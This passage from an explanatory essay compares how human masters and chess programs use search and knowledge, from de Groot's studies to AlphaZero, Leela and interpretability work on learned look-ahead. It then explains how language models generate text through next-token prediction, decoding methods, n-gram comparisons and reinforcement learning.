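De Groot compared five grandmasters with five experts, who are strong players below master level, in this same position. Four of the grandmasters chose moves that would almost certainly have won, and none of the experts did. The grandmasters' deepest lines averaged 6.8 plies and the experts' 6.6, contrary to the popular belief that masters play better because they see further ahead. Counting both sides' moves at every depth, the grandmasters mentioned 35 moves on average and the experts 31. One expert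 spent 22 minutes, mentioned about 60 moves and looked ten plies ahead, twice as far as Keres.

These figures count only what the players said, so they probably understate what they thought. Alekhine gave little more than a summary of his thinking. Ten players are also too few to rule out a moderate difference in depth, as the psychologist Dennis Holding objected. He argued that psychologists had overstated the importance of recognition and that stronger players do search further.

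Gobet repeated the experiment with 48 Swiss players and the same position, and reported these averages:

| Level (Elo rating) | First moves considered | Positions examined | Average depth in plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters (2200–2450) | 3.2 | 58.0 | 5.0 |
| Experts (2000–2200) | 4.8 | 58.3 | 4.6 |
| Class A (1800–2000) | 6.5 | 56.8 | 3.7 |
| Class B (1600–1800) | 4.8 | 33.9 | 2.9 |

The differences in the number of positions examined were not statistically significant. The masters searched deeper than the class B players, as Holding would expect. They also considered only half as many first moves as the class A players, as one would expect if they recognised the good moves sooner.

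Depth probably does not explain most of the difference in strength. By the Elo formula, the average master in this study would score about 97% against the average class B player, but searched only about two plies deeper. Differences in average depth accounted for about 19% of the variation in the quality of the moves chosen. Some of the extra depth may come from recognition, because a player who quickly discards bad moves has more time for the rest. The trend also may not continue among the strongest players. Gobet cites a study by Pertti Saariluoma in which international masters and grandmasters examined fewer positions than masters (23 versus 52) and searched less deeply.

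Evidence from a much simpler game is more favourable to Holding. In *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay*, van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) found that people trying to get four pieces in a row planned further ahead as they gained experience. The researchers estimated depth by fitting a search model to the players' moves, so they did not have to rely on what people said. But their players were learning a game with far fewer patterns than chess, so the result may not apply to people who have played chess for decades.

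Fast games, however, show that strong players can manage without long calculation. Grandmasters still play well in blitz chess, with only seconds for each move, and in exhibitions against many opponents at once. Gobet and Simon explain this by recognition, since there is little time to look ahead. But a few seconds are enough to calculate a short line, so these games don't show that strong players can manage without any calculation. Gobet and Simon also accept that selective search helps people play better when they have more time.

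Recognition and calculation are hard to separate because players have to make sense of each position they imagine, just as they do with the one on the board. A player who recognises more will therefore find better replies while calculating and judge the resulting positions more accurately. Gobet also concluded that the usual division between the two theories was unwarranted.

### Programs that imitated the human method

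If masters need to examine only a few dozen positions, a program with the right knowledge should not need to examine billions. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote an early program of this kind in 1958. It generated moves to serve each of its goals, such as keeping its pieces safe and controlling the centre. De Groot wrote in the 1960s that the program could play a sound opening, but he counted it among the "narrow specialists of mediocre ability".

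Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and an engineer, spent years on a program called Pioneer. He wanted it to follow only lines in which a piece had a definite target, and to consider only the other pieces that could help or get in the way. Pioneer solved some difficult composed positions, but it was never able to compete in tournaments. David Wilkins's PARADISE, from about 1980, used patterns to form plans and searched to test them. It found deep winning combinations while examining few positions, but Wilkins designed it for sharp tactical positions, not whole games.

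A later program, MORPH, learned its own patterns of attack and defence. Rautureau and Piette (2025) report in *CogniPlay* that it was still weaker than a conventional program rated 1600. They propose another program modelled on human play, for board games in general. It would use learned patterns to divide the legal moves into good and bad ones, and search only the good ones. The program is still a design, with no results.

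De Groot had identified the main difficulty early on. A program that chose moves like a master would need the master's experience in some form, but much of that experience is intuitive, and neither masters nor programmers could simply write it down. These programs were weak because they lacked that knowledge, so their weakness is poor evidence against the human method. Until the 1990s, that method worked better for people than full-width search did for machines.

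### Maia and the prediction of human moves

Neural networks can learn some of this knowledge from records of games, so nobody has to write it down. Maia, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a set of networks trained to predict the move a person will play, good or bad. Each network learned from online games between players in a narrow range of ratings, and it chooses a move with a forward pass, without searching. Its successor, Maia-2, uses one network for the different levels and takes the players' ratings into account. Ciancarini and Pareschi note that developers may build such models to resemble human decisions rather than to play as strongly as possible.

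Maia predicts the human move about half the time, more often than conventional chess programs do. This is better than it sounds, because players of the same strength often choose different moves in the same position. If 60% of them play one move and 40% another, a program that knows only the position and the players' level can be right at most 60% of the time, by always predicting the more popular move. Rautureau and Piette criticise the original Maia study for not estimating this limit. Without an estimate, it is hard to judge how good a given accuracy is.

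Maia's accuracy is good evidence that people's moves, including their mistakes, are partly predictable from the position and their level, but it is much weaker evidence about how people choose those moves. Someone might choose a move after ten minutes of calculation, and Maia might predict it in one forward pass because similar players often make similar moves. The test would count this as a match. To find out whether a program's process was human-like, researchers would have to compare more than the final move. They could test, for example, whether the program concentrates on the same few candidate moves as people do, or whether it has the same trouble with scrambled positions.

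### A master and Deep Blue

The master's figures below are averages for Gobet's Swiss masters and include only what they said aloud. Deep Blue's figures are for a search of about three minutes.

| | Master | Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Positions examined for one move | 58 | About 23 billion |
| Selectivity | About three first moves, with lines averaging five plies | Every move for about 12 plies, except where alpha-beta ruled it out; forcing lines much further |
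| Stored knowledge | Patterns from years of play and study, often hard to put into words | About 8,000 features, an opening book, a summary of grandmaster games and endgame databases |
| Typical errors | Not considering the best move, or overlooking a reply | Misjudging the position at the end of a line, including through the horizon effect |

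## How far search and knowledge can replace each other in chess

Deep Blue and Kasparov were almost evenly matched in 1997, although the machine examined some 60 million times as many positions a second. Kasparov's knowledge of the game evidently made up for an enormous amount of search. In a machine, unlike a grandmaster, programmers can change either the search or the evaluation and leave the other alone, so they can measure how much extra search makes up for less knowledge.

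### What an extra ply is worth

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, a programmer at Bell Labs, had copies of Belle, the chess machine he built with Joe Condon, play each other with the same evaluation function but different search depths, for example three plies against four. Each extra ply added about 250 rating points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 81% for the deeper copy. However, the gains levelled off above a rating of about 2000. Later self-play experiments with other machines had similar results.

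Even with perfect move ordering, each extra ply also multiplies the number of positions by about six (the square root of 35). A program would therefore need about six times the computation for each extra ply, even if the gain stayed the same.

A comparison with Deep Blue suggests that the rating gain from each extra ply shrinks as search gets deeper. Belle's final version examined around 160,000 positions a second, and the United States Chess Federation rated it 2250 in 1983. Deep Blue was about 800 times faster, enough to search nearly four plies deeper. At 250 points per ply, the extra depth would have given Deep Blue a rating of almost 3200, but Hsu put its performance against Kasparov at about 2875, and some of the improvement over Belle probably came from better evaluation. This is only a rough check, because the two ratings come from different pools and Deep Blue used part of its speed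 on forcing lines.

The gains probably shrink partly because an extra ply helps only if it changes the choice of move, and a deeper search is more likely to have found the best move already. Self-play may also exaggerate the value of depth, since both copies evaluate positions in the same way and differ only in how far ahead they search.

### When deeper search makes things worse

Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau proved that searching deeper leads to worse decisions in a large class of artificial game trees, which he called pathological. The result holds when the evaluation function is imperfect and the search stops before the end of the game.

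A small model shows how this can happen. Every position in it has two legal moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. It is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. The values of neighbouring positions are independent, and 62% of positions are won, the share that stays the same from one ply to the next. The evaluation function misjudges 10% of positions at random.

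The program now looks one ply ahead. In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. The program wrongly rates the position as won if it misjudges either of them, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. In a won position there is usually only one winning move, so a single misjudgement can again be enough, and the program is wrong about 7% of the time. The overall error rate is 0.38 × 19% + 0.62 × 7%, or nearly 12%, which is worse than not looking ahead. The error rate rises to 14% after two plies and 19% after four.

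The result changes if neighbouring positions have related values. In the extreme case, both moves always lead to positions with the same value, and half of all positions are won. The program then misjudges a won position only if it misjudges both moves, which happens just 1% of the time. The average error is still 10% after one ply, but it falls to 3% after two and 0.3% after four.

Nau found that the pathology disappeared when he built this kind of dependence into an artificial game. Chess has a lot of it, because most moves change the position only a little and a player who is a rook ahead usually stays a rook ahead. Many lines also end in checkmate or a large loss of material, which even a crude evaluation function scores correctly. Deeper search can still mislead a program in particular positions, as it did with Berliner's trapped bishop, but over whole games Thompson's deeper-searching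 machines won.

The model overstates the benefit of search because it treats the errors as independent. A real evaluation function that overrates a particular pawn formation will overrate it in every position where the formation appears, so searching more of these positions doesn't average out the error. Often the only practical remedy is a better evaluation function.

### Learned evaluation and AlphaZero

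Most chess programs up to and including Deep Blue consisted of a search function and an evaluation function. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) recalls working on such programs as a student and wondering, "Could intelligence be so simple?" In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which replaced both functions and learned chess by playing against itself.

AlphaZero's neural network has two outputs: a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which predicts the result of the game. The network guides a Monte Carlo tree search. In each round, the program follows a line from the present position, favouring moves that the policy rates highly or that have scored well so far. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average score of every move on the line. After a few hundred or a few thousand rounds, the program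 plays the move it has tried most often. Plaat points out that this search deliberately leaves moves out, which a generation of researchers brought up on minimax found hard to accept. In Shannon's terms, it is a Type B search in which the program has learned which moves to neglect.

The search also supplies the training data. Suppose the policy gives a sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the positions that follow score well in the search, which spends 60% of its rounds on the move. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the policy's 5% closer to 60% and the value output closer to the actual result of the game. The next search starts from a better network and finds better moves, which become the next targets. The network therefore always learns from moves that are somewhat better than those it would choose without search.

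*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second. Its opponent Stockfish, a conventional program with a hand-written evaluation function, examined 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 games of their 100-game match and drew the rest. Its better judgement made up for Stockfish examining almost 900 times as many positions per second. The difference in arithmetic may have been smaller, because each position AlphaZero examined needed a forward pass through a large network.

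Although AlphaZero never saw a human game, its network came to represent concepts that chess teachers talk about. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) recounts that McGrath and colleagues showed this in 2022 with probes, which are small models trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. Probes found the bishop pair (having both bishops, usually an advantage) most clearly in the middle to late layers, and only very late in training. A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the information, but the result suggests that some human chess concepts reflect the game itself and not just how people think about it.

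### Removing the search, or the network's strength

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested AlphaZero with and without its search. They did the same with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's plan. The ratings come from a tournament between the programs in their study:

| Program | Policy alone | Value of the position after each legal move | With 400 rounds of search |
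|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Leela's network, looking just one ply ahead, came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with its full search, so a better network can replace a good deal of search. But search still added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) also reports the diminishing returns that Thompson found. One network's rating rose from 1658 without search to 3251 with 100,000 rounds of search per move, but the last tenfold increase, from 10,000 rounds, added only 137 points. The project also trained a much smaller network to imitate the large one. Ten times as much search did not let the small network catch up. It reached 2873 with 100,000 rounds, while the large network reached about 3114 with 10,000.

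*CHSM8* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the program ChessLFM gained about 310 points from its own search but took about 30 times as long per move. With search, it scored about evenly against one of three rival networks that used only one forward pass per move, and slightly worse against the other two.

Stockfish's developers kept their fast search and in 2020 added a neural network small enough to evaluate positions at high speed. A move changes only a few squares, so most of the sums in the network's first layer stay the same, and the program recalculates only those that have changed. Ruoss and colleagues note that this network learned from the scores of an earlier Stockfish, which used human-written rules for judging positions. Because the earlier program produced those scores by searching with those rules, the network contains human knowledge as well as the results of search.

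Both designs have remained competitive. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives computer ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new network design made Leela more than 100 points stronger and helped it defeat Stockfish in major tournaments. The leading programs have changed how they evaluate positions, but they still use search.

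### A network trained on a search engine's scores

Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind wanted to know how much of a search engine's ability a neural network could learn. They took 10 million games from Lichess, a free chess website, and extracted about 530 million positions. The search engine Stockfish 16 then spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after it. These 15.3 billion estimates were the network's only training labels, and would have taken a single machine 8,864 days, or about 24 years, to produce.

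The network was a transformer, the type used in language models, in which parts of the input exchange information at each layer. The largest version had 270 million weights. Given a position and a move, the network learned to predict which of 128 bands contained Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. To play, the program ran the network on every legal move and chose the one with the highest predicted chance. This is technically a search among the legal moves, but it never generates the opponent's replies.

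The largest network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with 400 rounds of search (95.6%). A solution counted only if every move was right. Memory cannot explain the network's score, since only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data. Stockfish solved 99.8% with 50 milliseconds per legal move, the same time it had used for the labels.

The best-known result is a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It comes from 174 games of blitz chess on Lichess, played against humans only. This rating does not necessarily mean that the network would have beaten Kasparov, whose 2815 came from a different pool of players. Against other programs on Lichess, the network was rated 2299, while the Stockfish engine that produced its training labels was rated 2713.

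The gap of almost 600 points between the two ratings has several possible explanations. People often resign in lost positions, while programs play on and may escape defeat. Few people on Lichess play against programs, so the two rating scales may have drifted apart. Programs may also be better at punishing the network's occasional tactical mistakes. Later tests against other programs gave ratings between these two. *CHSM8* rated the three sizes of the network at 2403, 2584 and 2505 against Stockfish, with the middle size doing best. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) cites a rating of 2374 among programs for a different network without search, and warns against comparing it with Lichess ratings earned against people.

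Some of the network's failures came from having no plan and almost no record of the game. If a position occurs three times, either player can claim a draw, but the network could not tell whether a position had occurred before. It could also fail to finish a game it was winning. When Stockfish found a forced checkmate, it reported how many moves the mate would take, but the researchers recorded every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning. The network therefore never learned to prefer a mate in three to a mate in ten, and it might start towards one mate, switch to another on the next move, and make no progress.

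The researchers dealt with repetition by checking whether a move would cause a draw. When the network gave each of its top five moves a winning chance above 99% and Stockfish agreed, they let Stockfish choose among them. The program that played on Lichess therefore had some help from search, but only in positions that it should already have been winning.

A small network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to name Stockfish's best move directly was about 250 points weaker than one trained on the scores of moves, even with the same number of examples. They suspect that much of the difference arose because the first network saw only the best moves and never learned how bad the others were. Larger networks and more games generally improved the results, but the researchers could not say whether scaling up further would ever close the gap to Stockfish.

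### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays well without explicit search might have learned an enormous number of rules of thumb about the current position, or it might have learned to work out future moves during the forward pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of future moves inside Leela's network, run without its tree search. This network had learned from the search results of an earlier version of Leela.

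The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could alter the numbers for one square at a time. They chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not, because these were the most likely to require look-ahead.

In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook checkmates on h4. The researchers ran the network on this position and on a slightly altered one, for example with a piece added or removed. They selected changes that affected the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then repeated the original run but, at one layer, replaced the numbers for a single square with those from the altered run. If the probability of the correct move fell sharply, the original numbers for that square must have contained information that the network's choice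 depended on.

In the middle layers, the numbers on h4 were unusually important, although the rook would only arrive there two plies later. Across all the puzzles, replacing the numbers on the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. For even the most important unrelated square, the equivalent cut was only from 50% to roughly 37%.

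The researchers also found a component that carried information from the square of this later move back to the square of the first. One number in it controls how much passes between the two squares. Setting only this one of about 1.5 million such numbers to zero had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the later move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

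The interventions are stronger evidence than the probe because they show that the network uses the information. However, Jenner and colleagues selected difficult puzzles, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also followed only one line in each puzzle, so the results don't establish that the network searches, which would require comparing alternatives.

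*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested longer lines and alternative moves. It found traces of the player's moves up to the seventh ply, with only weak evidence for the seventh. In puzzles with two promising lines, damaging the information on one line's squares often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it had considered both. But the effects varied greatly with the type of position. The component that carried information backwards, from later moves to earlier ones, mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and much less in other puzzles. This looks more like a collection of specialised methods than a general search algorithm such as minimax.

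Look-ahead also does not guarantee that the network chooses the right move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined which move Leela's network would have chosen after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network would have chosen the correct move after an earlier layer, but its final choice was wrong. The same tests as before showed that the network had represented the winning line. Most of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, which the last layers tended to replace with a quiet, safer move. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on its choice, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

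Sandmann and colleagues then ran Leela's usual training search on these puzzles. On average, 93% of the search's rounds went to the correct move, and with enough search the complete program found the solutions that its network had rejected. The network's bias toward safe moves is probably sensible in most games, but explicit search can reveal when it is wrong.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found that a newer Leela network has largely separate pathways for different candidate moves. In one position, White could checkmate immediately, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and another move 35.8%. They traced the checkmate's low probability partly to the excessive weight the network gave to defending a pawn. A simple program that tried each legal move and tested for checkmate would have found the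 mate.

*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) also reports traces of future moves in an image generator that learned to draw its move on a picture of the board. Probes could predict the opponent's reply and the follow-up from the generator's internal numbers, and they did better than probes given the board and the correct first move. This is weaker evidence than Jenner and colleagues' interventions, because the information may be present without affecting the move.

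### The exchange rate between training and search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the amount of search that extra training could replace. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces to try to connect opposite sides of the board. Hex has simple rules and works on boards of any size. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then varied how many positions they could search before each move.

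On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training computation allowed a program to use about 15 times less search computation and play equally well. If T is the computation for training and S the computation for each search, strength stays roughly constant as long as

S × T^1.18

does. For example, a program that needs to search 225 positions per move could manage with 15 after ten times as much training, and with one after a hundred times as much. At that point there is no search left to remove.

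Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training. He explained the difference between them by noting that a search has to improve only one decision, whereas training has to improve decisions across all the positions that might arise. The rate compares proportions, not absolute amounts. Training uses far more computation than a single search, but it is done only once. The rate may differ in chess, since Jones's best programs could play 9×9 Hex perfectly and no program is known to play chess perfectly. Training also included search, since the programs searched 64 positions for every move of the games from which they learned.

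Leela's network also learned from the results of tree searches, and Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from Stockfish's. Their largest network took about 0.06 seconds per position, compared with 1.5 seconds for the Stockfish that labelled its data. At that rate, the network would have to play about 520 million moves to save as much time as Stockfish spent on the labels, not counting the time spent training the network. Removing explicit search from a chess program moves the work into training and into the network, which still does some look-ahead during its forward pass. So far, this has not produced a player as strong as the best programs that search.

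## How a language model writes by predicting the next token

A chess network that plays without search chooses each move from the results of forward passes. A language model writes in much the same way, choosing one token at a time, but it has no opponent and usually no test of success as clear as checkmate.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". The program replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary, which usually holds tens of thousands of tokens or more. In one forward pass, the network uses these numbers to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. With a vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the results are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5%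 and 9.0%.

The program chooses a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It stops when it chooses a special end token or reaches a length limit. In this basic loop, it never changes an earlier token. Programs save some intermediate results to avoid repeating work, but they could recompute all of them from the text, so the text is all that each step needs from the earlier steps.

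### Whole texts and the training loss

The next-token probabilities also determine the probability of a whole text, through the chain rule:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. If a model gives "It" a probability of 0.05 at the start of a text, "rained" 0.02 after "It", and "today" 0.1 after "It rained", then the probability that a text begins "It rained today" is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand.

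The rule is exact and holds for any way of assigning probabilities to texts, so writing one token at a time does not in itself mean ignoring what comes later. The right probability for the first token depends on all the ways the text might continue. A model with the right probabilities at every step would produce coherent essays as often as people do, but getting those probabilities right is difficult.

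Training uses a loss to measure how wrong each prediction is. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.61. The losses for the tokens in "It rained today" are 3.00, 3.91 and 2.30. They add up to 9.21, the negative logarithm of the whole sentence's probability, one in ten thousand. So lowering the average loss per token is the same as making the training texts as a whole more probable.

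The loss also penalises false confidence. Suppose a context is followed by "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. With 0.99 for "tea" and 0.01 for "coffee", the average loss is 1.39. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because many texts could reasonably continue in several ways.

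### Choosing from the probabilities

The program must choose which token to write from the probabilities the network's output gives. It can always take the most probable token, which programmers call greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature allows a compromise between the two. The program divides every score by the temperature before calculating the probabilities, so a temperature of 0.5 turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into 4, 2 and 0. The tokens stay in the same order, but the most probable one becomes more likely to be drawn and the others less likely.

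| Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1, least likely token removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | – |

The last column shows nucleus sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. The program keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold, here 90%, and draws the next token from that group. The group may contain only one token when the next token is almost certain, or hundreds when many tokens are plausible.

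Holtzman and colleagues tested ways of choosing the next token on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Aiming for the most probable text made the model repeat itself. Continuing a news item about stranded whales, it said several times that strandings had risen by more than 50%. Each repetition of a phrase made another one more probable. Drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities soon produced nonsense, because tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, each with a tiny probability, together came up too often. If the chance of drawing one is just 1% at each step, about 87% of 200-token passages will contain at least one, and the model then has to continue from it. Newer models presumably give unsuitable tokens less probability, but the method of choosing tokens is still separate from the network and can change the text a good deal.

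### Searching for the most probable text

Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable text, just as the greedy chess program missed the best move. Suppose the first token can be A, with a probability of 0.6, or B, with 0.4. A's most probable continuation has a probability of 0.4, and B's has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A, which gives a sequence with a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Starting with B would have given 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

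Beam search can find the better sequence because it keeps several partial texts at once. Here it keeps two, so after the first step it has both A and B. It extends each with every possible next token, multiplies the probabilities and keeps the two most probable results, whichever first token they began with. The sequence that starts with B now has the highest probability. This is search in the full sense, and its evaluation function is the probability of the text so far.

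Beam search still drops partial texts without proof that they are worse, so it can also miss the best one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured how often this happened when a neural network translated 2,169 English sentences into German. To be certain of finding the most probable translation, they used the fact that a text's probability can only fall as it gets longer. Once a partial translation is less probable than the best complete one found so far, the program can safely drop it, just as alpha-beta discards only moves that it has shown can't affect the result.

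Greedy decoding missed the most probable translation for 73.6% of the sentences, and beam search with ten partial texts missed it for 57.7%. But for 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. BLEU, a standard score for overlap with human translations, fell from 30.3 with beam search to 2.1 with exact search, which always finds the most probable translation.

This happens partly because token probabilities are multiplied together. Twenty good tokens with a probability of 0.7 each have a joint probability of only 0.0008, so if the model mistakenly gives the empty translation a probability of 0.001, the empty translation scores higher. The less thorough search gave better results because it missed the model's worst mistake. Berliner saw something similar in chess, where search led programs to positions that the evaluation function misjudged.

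The empty translations would rarely have appeared in random draws. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) tested several translation systems on held-out text, drawing 1,000 translations of each sentence. Only 7% to 29% of the sentences produced any empty translations, usually just one. The most probable outcome need not be a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but even that sequence is very unlikely. A model's probabilities can therefore describe ordinary text quite well and still be a poor measure of quality. Programs that draw many answers and select one usually need some other way to compare them, such as a verifier.

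### From letter counts to transformers

The loop is much older than neural language models. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated English as a series of random choices whose probabilities depend on earlier choices, and produced samples by hand. To continue from a given letter, he opened a book at random, read on until he found that letter and copied the one after it. Letters chosen with equal probability gave strings such as "XFOML". Letters chosen according to the previous letter gave a mix of real words and word-like strings, such as "ANDY TOBE SEACE". When he chose whole words, each according to the one before, the sample included the phrase "attack on an English writer that the character of this".

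In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon measured how much the statistics of English improve prediction by calculating the average uncertainty of the next letter in bits. This is the same quantity as an ideal predictor's training loss, except that it uses base-2 logarithms. If all 26 letters are equally likely, the uncertainty is 4.70 bits. It falls to 4.14 if the predictor knows how common each letter is, to 3.56 if it also knows the previous letter, and to about 3.3 if it knows the previous two.

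Tables of longer sequences did not exist, so Shannon asked people to guess the next character. One person guessed 89 of the 129 characters in a passage correctly on the first try. Shannon estimated from such experiments that knowing the previous 100 letters reduces uncertainty about the next letter to about one bit, the same as in a choice between two equally likely letters. Counts of short letter sequences therefore leave out much of what makes English predictable.

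An n-gram model extends the counting to longer sequences of tokens. A 5-gram model predicts each token from the previous four. If those four occur together 200 times in the training text and "Paris" follows 150 times, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 75%. The model's objective is to minimise average loss on the training text, and these fractions give the lowest loss possible for a model that uses only the previous four tokens.

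Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, tested how well counting can predict the next token with modern amounts of data. Their model takes the longest stretch at the end of the text that also occurs in its training data, and counts which tokens follow it there. With 360 billion tokens of training data, it gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. When the matching stretch was at least 15 tokens long, the figure was over 75%.

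This model was good at finishing long words and common phrases. It could complete "Trinity College" after "educated at Tr", but it was bad at predicting which name would follow "educated at". Even with hundreds of billions of tokens of data, the stretch of recent text it could match was typically only six tokens long, and it had to ignore everything earlier.

A transformer can use the whole context up to some limit, and it stores weights instead of counts. Svete and Cotterell (2024) proved in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* that a transformer with certain simplified ways of exchanging information between tokens can reproduce any n-gram model exactly. Trained transformers also partly resemble n-gram models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) recounts evidence that, as a network trains, its predictions first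 come to follow the frequencies of single tokens and later those of longer and longer sequences.

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) tried to describe a small transformer's predictions with 378 counting rules. A rule could use up to seven of the latest tokens, and it could skip some of them or let any token stand in their place. The best-fitting rule matched the transformer's top prediction 78% of the time on children's stories, and 68% of the time for a larger model trained on Wikipedia.

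Nguyen picked the best rule for each token after seeing the transformer's prediction, so these percentages don't show that simple rules could replace the transformer. A single procedure fixed in advance, which used the longest match of up to seven tokens, agreed with the transformer only 57% of the time. Nguyen stresses that the rules describe many of the predictions but don't explain why a particular rule fits a particular prediction. He also thinks that leading models clearly go well beyond such rules. Looking up which tokens followed similar ones is hardly enough to write a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request.

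Transformers do not always learn to predict the next token better than simpler methods. In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on artificial languages. When the next-token probabilities after each context were arbitrary, simple counting methods learned them better. When the contexts shared underlying features, so that learning about one helped with others, the transformers did better than methods designed for n-gram models. Human languages are much more like the second case. For example, reading about tired dogs helps someone predict what a sentence about weary dogs will say.

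An n-gram model and a transformer can train on the same text with the same objective and end up with very different abilities. The objective rewards good probabilities, however the model arrives at them. A model could predict what follows "48 + 35 =" by remembering the answer or by adding the numbers, and if that sum was in the training text, its loss might be the same either way. Finding out which method it uses would require testing it on a sum it had not seen.

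### What reinforcement learning changes

A base model is a language model that has only been trained to predict the next token in a large body of text. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), Kelsey Piper describes asking the base version of GPT-2 who was president in 1880. It continued her words as though they came from the middle of a history book, inventing details about a president who resigned. GPT-2 is weak by current standards, but a better base model can have the same problem, because the text that follows a question often isn't its answer.

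Developers therefore continue the training, usually starting with examples of people making requests and receiving suitable replies. This instruction tuning can use the same loss as before on different text. Reinforcement learning then changes the objective. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a person, another model or a verifier scores them. Suppose three of ten answers to a mathematics problem are correct. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens in those three more probable in that context and the tokens in the other seven less probable.

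After this, the probabilities no longer estimate what a person would write next. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. ChatGPT may be able to predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word, but it will often write a different ending because its training discouraged swearing.

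Maia and AlphaZero differ in a similar way, since Maia's probabilities predict human moves and AlphaZero's favour strong ones, but both networks turn a position into probabilities over moves. Reinforcement learning changes a language model's weights, but the model still turns the text so far into probabilities over the next token. The program still chooses a token, adds it to the text and repeats, because this loop doesn't depend on how the weights were trained.

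### The dispute over "just a next-token predictor"

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". In their view, a model strings words together according to how words combine in its training text, without reference to what they mean. *In defense of stochastic parrots* defends the label by pointing out that real parrots can mimic speech very well without understanding words as people do. Tyler Austin Harper argued in The Atlantic in 2025 that language models write by making statistical guesses about the next word, not by thinking. *The Mouth is Not the Brain* (2026) makes the narrower claim that next-token prediction gives a model no direct incentive to represent causes or work out what would have happened in other circumstances.

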